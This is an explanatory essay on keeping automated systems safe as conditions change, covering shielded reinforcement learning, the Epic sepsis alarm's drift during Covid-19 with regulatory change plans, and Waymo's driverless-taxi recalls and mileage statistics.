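In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) test whether a simple backup controller could still bring a robot back to safety after a given action. The test is suited to robots with continuous positions and speeds. The method also needs a set of safe states that the robot never leaves while the backup controller is in charge.

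Before allowing an action, the shield predicts the robot's state after that action and after each of the next N steps under the backup. It surrounds each prediction with a region that reflects the uncertainty. The shield allows the action if every region lies within the safe area and the last one also lies within the backup's set. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The predictions come from Gaussian processes, statistical models whose margin of error is larger where they have less data.

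Goodall and Belardinelli set a permitted failure probability for each step, and these probabilities add up over a run. If the permitted probability is one in 10,000 per step, the bound on the probability of failure over 1,000 steps is 10%. The measured results were better than such bounds. In all ten simulated tasks, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1 by the end of training. In seven of them, it also earned the highest average reward among the methods that reached that safety level.

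The shielded agent was safer than agents trained with less strict methods, but it earned fewer points. On one obstacle course, it earned 22.9 points and stayed safe, while a method that only penalizes violations during learning earned 34.2 with a measured safety probability of 0. On a pole-balancing task with a target speed, the shielded agent earned 30.7 points with full safety, and the penalty method earned 171 with a safety probability of 81%.

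The shielded agent violated its limits early in training, before its predictions were accurate enough. The method is meant to protect an agent while it learns, but it protects least when the agent has the least experience. An engineer could collect the first data under the backup controller alone, but that data might be of little use for predicting what happens in the rest of the robot's range.

In a test with a one-legged hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never controlled the robot. The robot earned all 1,000 points available for staying upright, but its score provided no evidence that it had learned to hop forward. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends heavily on the backup controller and on how large a safe set engineers can verify for it. Verifying large enough sets for complex robots remains an open problem.

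The larger margin of error in unfamiliar states helps when a robot enters a new area, because the shield switches to the backup sooner. It does not help when a familiar area changes. After thousands of measurements in a dry aisle, the model's margin is narrow, and a leak does not widen it. Until new data outweigh the old, the shield's predictions are wrong but still have a narrow margin.

A leak can also invalidate the backup controller. A controller that keeps the robot within a certain set of states on a dry floor may let it slide out of that set on a wet floor. The method assumes that a working backup and its set exist, and it gives no guarantee without them. Designing a backup requires some knowledge of how the robot moves. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller from an approximation of the simulator's dynamics. Someone working with a physical robot would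 need another source of that knowledge.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents a shield that tries to recognize altered dynamics directly by inferring hidden properties of the surroundings during use. It blocks actions whose predicted outcomes are too uncertain. In simulations with dynamics outside the training range, it led to fewer safety violations than other methods. However, it needs an existing dataset to learn from, its guarantees assume a particular form for the safety cost, and the experiments did not include a physical robot.

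### Agents that adapt from recent experience

Some agents adapt without changing their networks. Their developers train them on many tasks and then freeze the networks. In a new task, the agent receives the record of its earlier attempts as an extra input, and its choices change as the record grows. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a form of shield to such agents. Each unsafe event adds to a total for the attempt, and the aim is to keep the average total per attempt within a set limit.

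Several networks estimate the further cost that each candidate action would lead to, and the shield uses the highest estimate. For agents with continuous actions, it draws eight candidates and gives each a weight:

weight = exp(−max(0, predicted cost − remaining budget))

An action that fits the budget has weight 1. With a remaining budget of 2, an action with a predicted cost of 3 has weight 0.37. If these were the only two candidates, the agent would choose the over-budget one 27% of the time. The method therefore only discourages actions that a strict shield would block, and Kwon and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safety over a whole run. A strict version gave similar results in most tasks, but they preferred the softer one because a strict cut-off is very sensitive to small errors in the estimates.

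The evaluation covers five benchmarks, with 100 new tasks in each, and compares the shielded agent with the same type of agent without a shield.

| Benchmark | Change in reward | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a hidden goal in a dark room | +46% | −47% |
| Controlling a four-legged robot's speed | +31% | −74% |
| Controlling a two-legged runner's speed | −39% | −81% |

In the other two benchmarks, both navigation tasks, the shielded agent's cost was higher at first and fell below the other agent's only in the second or third attempt. An agent that needs a few attempts to recognize its surroundings is a poor choice where the first accident is serious. The two-legged runner lost the most reward and had the largest prediction errors, which Kwon and colleagues suggest made the shield too cautious. When the researchers set the cost budget close to zero, even small estimation errors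 caused the agents to exceed it.

These tests measure adaptation to a new task more than to a changing one. In the dark room, for example, the developers trained the agent with goals and obstacles near the centre and tested it with both near the edges. In the speed-control tasks, the target speed stayed the same from one attempt to the next. If the surroundings changed halfway through, the record would mix evidence from two situations, and the experiments do not show how quickly the agent would recover. The agent also has no verified fallback, so if every candidate exceeds the remaining budget, it still takes one of them.

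### When the change falls outside the model

Once the surroundings leave the range that a shield was built for, its approval of an action is little evidence that the action is safe. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that restricts the agent to provably safe actions while the surroundings behave as the proof assumes. When they don't, the agent may take other actions, including unsafe ones, and its training steers it back towards situations that the model covers. This makes sense if the proof no longer justifies the "safe" actions and another action might work better. However, it also lifts the restrictions when developers know the least about what will happen.

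*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* handles the problem by changing the model. Engineers write their assumptions about the surroundings as logical rules, and a monitor detects when an assumption fails. A program then uses the observations to repair the rules and build a new shield. In tests on a simulated mine pump and an Atari game, agents with this shield followed the logical rules as conditions changed and earned close to the best possible reward. As with the monitors for cruise control, the repair starts only after an assumption has failed.

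The robot could be lost if it waits for a failure near the edge, so it can instead watch for slips in the middle of the aisle, where they do no harm. Suppose it slips as often there as near the edge, and it closes the short path beside the drop after any slip in the last 50 steps. On a wet floor, with a 2% chance of slipping at each step, this rule leaves the path open 36% of the time. On a dry floor, with a 0.4% chance, it closes the path unnecessarily 18% of the time. If the robot looks at the last 400 steps and closes the path after four slips, the two error rates fall to about 4% and 8%. But after a leak, the robot takes an average of 200 steps on the wet floor to slip four more times, and it may use the path beside the drop many times before then.

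## A hospital alarm after its patients changed, and rules for updating medical software

Hospital prediction software is built from the records of earlier patients, and its predictions are reliable only while new patients resemble them. When Covid-19 arrived in spring 2020, hospitals began treating very different patients. Within three weeks, the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm used in hundreds of US hospitals, was flagging more than twice the usual share of patients, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched it off.

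### How Epic validated the alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model adds up weighted items from a patient's record and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

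Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 past patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The encounters came from three health systems and dated from 2013 to 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). Such models are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside studies of 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of only 0.65.

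One of those studies covered 38,455 stays at Michigan's own hospital, all before the pandemic. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and left 83% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. One reason the model was less accurate than claimed is that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which a Michigan researcher calls imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic replied that the threshold was low and that each hospital has to choose its own. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than 67% of sepsis cases. The alarm was therefore already weak at this hospital before Covid-19, although the study appeared only in 2021.

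### Alerts in 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used an alert threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals' records by the week of the first Covid-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
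| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and, on average, sicker patients. Wong and colleagues accept that this could explain the higher share, but the missing patients cannot account for all of it. Even if none of them would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), not 21%. The other 410 alerts per day came from patients who were new or in worse condition.

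Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 hospitalization, because nurses reported getting too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, and one of them chaired the hospital committee that decided to pause the alerts. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, so it can't confirm that the alerts were spurious. It notes that even correct alerts can overwhelm staff, and that the usual response to an alert was designed for bacterial sepsis and might not suit Covid-19.

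The hospital could switch the alarm off because the alarm only gives advice, and staff could return to their own judgement. Doing so gave up a small benefit to remove a large burden. In the study of Michigan's earlier stays, the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, but it had flagged about 38 stays for every such patient it found.

### Three kinds of change

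Finlayson and colleagues use the term dataset shift for a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. A shift can take three basic forms, which can be described using x for a patient's record and y for whether the patient has sepsis.

| What changes | In terms of probability | Example from a hospital in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who the patients are | P(x) changes, but P(y given x) does not | Planned operations stop, so fewer healthy patients come in |
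| How often the condition occurs | P(y) changes, but P(x given y) does not | Bacterial sepsis becomes more or less common |
| What the same signs mean | P(y given x) changes because P(x given y) does | A fever is more often due to a virus |

If only the mix of patients changes, the model can still be right about each type, but it may do badly on types that were rare in its training data. If only the frequency of sepsis changes, developers can usually correct the predicted risks by rescaling them. If the signs change meaning, the model's weights are wrong, and developers need new cases to relearn them. Finlayson and colleagues believe this happened at Michigan, where the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. All three changes probably occurred together, and the alert counts alone can't separate them.

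Administrative and software changes can also cause a shift. Finlayson and colleagues list new diagnosis codes, updates to record software, and payment rules that lead hospitals to document more sepsis even if it hasn't become more common among patients.

### False alarms when only prevalence changes

Prevalence is the share of patients who have a condition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a model with a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6% among hospital stays where the prevalence was 3.3%. The share of its alerts that are correct is

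(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

At a prevalence of 3.3%, this gives about 15% true alerts, or roughly six false alerts for each true one, which agrees with *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The following table varies the prevalence among 10,000 patients while keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed.

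| Prevalence | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 62 | 1,228 | 95% |
| 3.3% | 205 | 1,199 | 85% |
| 10% | 620 | 1,116 | 64% |
| 28% | 1,736 | 893 | 34% |

The alarm works the same way for each type of patient in every row, but a nurse would find it almost useless in the first row and quite helpful in the last. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would not notice the difference, because AUROC does not depend on prevalence.

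The same arithmetic suggests that prevalence alone did not cause the surge in 2020. Before the pandemic, the model flagged 18% of all stays at Michigan and 33% of stays with sepsis. With fixed sensitivity and specificity, the overall share could not have doubled, because it would have reached only 33% even if every patient had had sepsis. The comparison is rough, since these figures are per stay and the 24-hospital figures are per day, but it suggests that the model had also begun to flag a larger share of patients with sepsis, of patients without it, or of both.

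### What a monitor can detect before outcomes arrive

A drift monitor is a run-time monitor that compares a model's recent inputs, outputs or accuracy with those from an earlier period. It can detect some changes immediately, such as a missing laboratory value, an older group of patients or a jump in the number of alerts, because they appear in data the hospital already has.

In the 24-hospital figures, the timing of a warning depends on which measure is monitored. Suppose a monitor raises a warning when a weekly figure is more than three standard deviations above its average for the eight weeks before the first case. The share of patients with an alert crosses its limit of 10.3% one week after the first case. The number of alerts stays just below its limit of 1,047 for another week and crosses it the week after, because the falling number of patients hides the rise. A single hospital would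 have noisier figures, so its limits would have to be wider.

Neither warning shows whether the alerts are correct. In the worked example, alerts might rise from about 1,400 to 2,600 per 10,000 patients because sepsis now affects 28% of them, in which case two thirds of the alerts are correct. Alerts might also rise by almost the same amount because specificity has fallen to 75% while prevalence is still 3.3%, in which case 92% are false. The hospital should add staff in the first case and consider switching the alarm off in the second.

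To tell them apart, the monitor needs data on which patients had sepsis. Under the definition most common in research, a patient counts only after staff have ordered a culture, started a course of antibiotics and recorded organ damage, which may appear a day after the suspected infection. A hospital also needs about 100 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 62% to 50%, with a 5% chance of a false warning. At a prevalence of 3.3%, that means about 3,000 admissions. Patients whom nobody tests or treats never count as cases, so if the alarm misses them, the monitor doesn't record the miss.

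The alarm can also influence the outcomes used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders help classify the patient as having sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, warn that this can make a model look more accurate than it is, and that there is no standard solution. Running the model with its scores hidden from staff avoids the problem, but this is harder once a hospital depends on the alerts.

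### The alarm since 2020

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a collection of decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Michigan had resumed alerts from the first version before adopting the second.

The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With each hospital system's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organizations still used the first.

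Local tuning accounts for differences between hospitals, but not for changes after the tuning. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version on records from early 2023 and ran it silently at Mass General Brigham for over five months in 2024. They checked its accuracy weekly and found no drift. This is good evidence that the model's accuracy stays steady through an ordinary spring and summer, but little evidence of how it would perform in another pandemic.

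### Approving later changes in advance

Hospitals used sepsis alarms for years without review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2022 the agency said software that calculates a patient's risk of a condition should count as a medical device, as MedTech Dive reported when the FDA first authorized a sepsis tool. Review creates what *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) calls the update problem. A model can become outdated as patients change if the regulator approves only the submitted version, but if the regulator approves a model that keeps learning, patients will eventually be assessed by a version that nobody at the agency has examined. The FDA traditionally allowed no changes to an approved model, according to *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024).

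FDA's newer approach is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes later changes when it first applies for approval. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which FDA kept in the current version of August 2025. The examples below show what a plan for a sepsis alarm might contain.

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer may make. For example, it may retrain the model once a year on recent records, using the same inputs.
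2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and install each new version, with pass marks fixed in advance. A new version might have to catch 60% of cases, with at least 20% of its alerts correct, among patients whose records played no part in training.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks. Retraining might improve average results but worsen them for pregnant patients, so the protocol would test that group separately.

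Once the FDA has authorized the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, but it may not release a version that fails the pass marks. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that a plan can cover retraining or new scanners, but not a new intended use or changes that introduce new risks.

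Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has already received an update under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on patients who were not in the training data and compared it with the old version in subgroups to confirm it was no worse. These tests protect patients against a bad update, but they can detect a change in the patient population only if the test data include it.

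The maker of a device without a change plan has less freedom to update it. The FDA cleared a sepsis alarm from Bayesian Health without such a plan on 30 April 2026, almost 14 months after receiving the application (FDA, 2026). Review of an update might take less time, but the 43% rise in alerts in 2020 happened within weeks.

### The European rule

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale, whenever the provider substantially modifies the system. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider had already planned at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. The Act's term "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law, so a manufacturer may have to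 satisfy two different tests for one update.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. A proposed reform of the medical device law would add change plans like the American ones.

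### Changes that nobody listed

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that these plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that manufacturers of innovative systems often can't anticipate them. But a plan lists changes to the software, not to the world. Although no plan from 2018 would have mentioned Covid-19, a general permission to retrain on recent records would have covered it.

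The objection is stronger for data and tests. Dutta and colleagues trained their local model on about 250,000 encounters from five months. In three weeks, the same hospitals would collect about 35,000, including roughly 1,000 cases of sepsis, and early in a pandemic conditions would be changing rapidly even during those weeks. If the tests used stored records from before the pandemic, the old model might also meet the pass marks while a version suited to Covid-19 might not. The manufacturer would have to decide in advance when to replace the test data, without knowing what the next change would be. If the model needed a new input, such as a Covid-19 test result, permission to retrain with the old inputs would not be enough.

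In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2023) propose that regulators approve specific combinations of use and context, and revise the list as evidence accumulates from models, tests and limited use. A sepsis alarm might first be approved to alert nurses on ordinary adult wards. If many patients then had a new disease, the wards would no longer match the approved context, and the alarm would run without alerting nurses until someone had evidence that it worked under the new conditions. This requires people to state where the evidence applies, but not to predict the disease. Regulators of driverless cars already do something similar when they expand a permit or order a recall.

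This approach still depends on noticing that the context has changed, which the alert rate may not show at first. In the week of the first Covid-19 case, 9% of patients had alerts, which was normal. The approach also needs someone who can withdraw permission quickly, and a national regulator may be too slow. A hospital can switch off an alarm without first finding the cause, just as the engineers could switch off Remote Agent. At Michigan, the hospital's own committee had the authority to do this and did so within four weeks.

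## Driverless taxis tested for one set of road conditions

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, operates several thousand driverless taxis in US cities. The cars have nobody on board to take over, and when one stops, it may be in the middle of a street. Waymo cannot prove that the cars are safe, so it relies on tests, a record of miles driven, and limits on where and when they operate.

### What an operator offers instead of a proof

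On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. No driver can rule out every collision of this kind while moving at a useful speed, for the same reason that the warehouse robot could not allow for people appearing from nowhere. The operator therefore argues that the risk is acceptably low, usually drawing on five things.

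1. Operating conditions limit the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which the car may drive. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that a car at Waymo's level of automation handles all the driving, but only within such limits. If something fails, the car has to come to a safe stop by itself.
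2. Scenario tests put the software into a chosen situation, such as a stopped school bus on a four-lane road, and check whether it keeps certain properties.
3. Simulation repeats these scenarios with many variations, including some that are too dangerous to stage.
4. Road miles show how often the car crashes in real traffic.
5. A safety case is a written argument that connects the main claim, that the risk is acceptable, to narrower claims and the evidence for each.

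For school buses, a safety case might claim that the car recognizes a bus with flashing lights, that it stops, that it stays stopped until the lights go off, and that no software update changes this. Tests can support the first three claims for the variations testers thought of, but the fourth has to be checked again with every update.

Operating conditions are the easiest part to change. In spring 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, published by NHTSA, 2026). Waymo had no final repair, so it tightened the weather limits and updated the cars' maps. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA. This was a recall, the legal procedure for correcting a safety defect, but a software recall seldom takes cars off the road because the company can send them an update.

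### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If the chance of a death is r per mile and the miles are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which that probability falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. The earlier estimate for 3,000 clean runs of Remote Agent used the same rule.

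Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If people do die, the requirement rises:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
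| --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to a Government Technology report on the Austin school district's complaints. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 3 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

In 2016 the main obstacle was fleet size. Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 cars, and a fleet that size, driving at Kalra and Paddock's round-the-clock pace, would cover 275 million miles in 102 days. Real taxis would take longer because they wait, charge and go in for cleaning. However, the software may change before they finish. Waymo began replacing its release of 20 August 2025 after 77 days.

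Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury crashes takes fewer miles. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). To see how much chance could affect such a figure, suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same miles and Waymo's cars had two. The 95% interval for the reduction would run from 82% to 99%.

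The human benchmark also has to match where and when Waymo's cars drive, so a national average that includes rural roads and drunk drivers would not be a fair comparison. But even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, a measured reduction of 95% would still be 90% after correction. Fairly large errors in the benchmark would therefore not overturn the evidence that these cars have fewer serious crashes in ordinary traffic.

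A low overall crash rate is much weaker evidence of safety in unusual situations. Suppose the car crashes 95% less often than a human in most driving, but 100 times as often in one situation that makes up one mile in 10,000. Its overall rate is 0.9999 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.06 of the human rate, so the operator could still truthfully report 94% fewer crashes. Hogan makes a similar criticism in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writing that the cars seem very good at normal driving but have trouble when something unexpected happens.

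Crash figures also leave out dangerous events that don't end in a collision. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault behind its 2025 recall or the closed-lane incidents behind its November 2026 recall, so neither affected its crash comparison.

### Old software and other roads

Miles driven before an update are weaker evidence about the car after it, and with one assumption we can calculate how much weaker. Suppose the fleet drove N miles on the old software and m miles on the new, all without a certain type of crash, and that the update multiplied the rate of such crashes by at most k. If the new rate is r, the old rate was at least r/k. The probability of the clean record is then at most e^(−r(m + N/k)), and the upper limit becomes

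r ≈ 3 / (m + N/k).

Each old mile therefore counts for 1/k of a new one. The table assumes 100 million old miles and 5 million new ones.

| Largest increase the update could have caused | Upper limit, per 100 million miles |
| --- | --- |
| None (k = 1) | 2.9 |
| Twofold | 5.5 |
| Tenfold | 20 |
| No limit | 60 |

The bottom row uses only the new miles. An engineer who wants a lower limit must justify a value for k, which is another form of the bounded-change assumption. Reading the changed code and rerunning old scenarios can help, but they cannot rule out unexpected effects from an update.

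The same formula covers a move to different roads, with k as the factor by which the new roads may be more dangerous for the car. City driving provides little evidence about how the car handles closed freeway lanes, because it rarely meets them there. Even freeway driving may include few closures. If a fleet has driven 5 million freeway miles and one in 500 ran past a lane closure, it has only 10,000 miles of relevant experience. With no incidents in those miles, the upper limit is still 3 incidents per 10,000 miles.

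The rule of three also requires each mile to be an independent trial, but all the cars run nearly the same software. A single fault can therefore appear across the whole fleet on the same night, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. Suppose the cars pass 50 sets of roadworks 200 times each without trouble. If the outcome depends mainly on the layout of the cones, this is closer to 50 tests than to 10,000. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 6% of layouts rather than 0.03% of passes.

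### A third of San Francisco without power

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark signals, and each car had a rule to treat them as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

A car could also send a request to a remote employee to confirm its interpretation of the situation. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and the checks had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests came in at once that they piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

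Success in small outages was poor evidence about a large one, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and each moving car in the affected area makes one request every 8 minutes on average.

| Cars in the affected area | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 80 | They make about 10 requests a minute, and hardly any car waits |
| 320 | They make about 40 requests a minute, just as many as the staff can answer |
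| 800 | About 320 cars keep moving and 480 stand still, each waiting about 12 minutes |

In the last row, moving cars make requests as fast as the staff can answer them, and the other 480 cars are in the queue. At 40 answers a minute, the average wait is 12 minutes. Repeated tests of one car at one dark signal would never reveal this failure, because it depends on how many cars need help at the same time.

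The fleet had also grown since Waymo introduced the checks. A recall in June 2024 covered 672 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, 2024), and the school-bus recall in December 2025 covered 3,067. Waymo acknowledged that it had to adapt the procedure to its current scale.

Stopping to ask was a reasonable fallback for one car at one intersection, but not for hundreds of cars on crowded streets, where they could block other traffic, including emergency vehicles. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Parking at the kerb was a better fallback, but it works only if a car can reach the kerb, which is harder once traffic has stopped.

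Waymo then began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces requests but also removes some human checks. If a car mistakes a working signal for a dark one, an employee may no longer have the chance to correct it. Waymo could instead have kept the checks and limited the number of cars in an area so that the staff could always keep up.

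### School buses after the repair

In most circumstances, American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. Waymo's engineers knew this, and the cars usually stopped, but some of them set off again too soon.

Waymo explained why in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA. The software had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no such problem until the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

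The 100 million miles Waymo had completed by July could not have revealed this behaviour, because it appeared only with the August release. The engineers had changed the prediction software and left the rule about school buses as it was. To catch the fault before release, they would have had to rerun the school-bus scenarios with the new software and let each one continue until the bus moved off, because the car would have passed any test that ended when it stopped.

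Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) on 17 October, after media reports about an incident in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December and reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November.

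The school district in Austin, Texas, did not believe the updates were working. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, it described a car that passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined.

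An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the update, had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

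The repaired software may have worked as intended here. In the August fault, a car left because its software treated it as being in the way, while this car left because a remote assistant quickly gave it a wrong answer. A test for the first cause would not detect the second, although both violate the requirement that the car stay stopped until the bus has turned off its signals. During the blackout, the remote staff had instead answered too slowly.

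A safer design could require a second confirmation before the car accepts a "no" from an assistant. A wrong "no" may send the car towards children, while a wrong "yes" only makes it wait a little longer than necessary. However, two people looking at the same unclear video might make the same mistake.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the 2025 repair was adequate. A query requests information and does not mean the agency has found that the repair failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented six. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA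 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. To estimate the current failure rate, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met since March.

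In these cases, staying stopped was a safe fallback and a legal duty. Elsewhere, such as in front of a fire engine, staying stopped can be dangerous, so the cars need a rule for getting out of the way. The August fault arose when the car applied that rule to a vehicle it should have waited for.

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The January incident suggests that matching human drivers is not a demanding standard. But passing a stopped school bus is illegal even for a car that does it less often than other drivers, so Waymo's general argument from crash rates does not address the school district's complaint.

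### Roadworks on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its recall filing of June 2026, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, shows how the cars then dealt with roadworks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars learn about closures |
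| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
| 25 June | The cars begin to return to freeways |

Roadworks are an ordinary part of freeway driving, so this situation was foreseeable. In Phoenix, the construction zones had been planned in advance, and better information about closures could keep the cars away from them. That information would not correct the error in the Bay Area, where cars already on the freeway beside a closed lane drove between the cones. Their software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding some other hazard.

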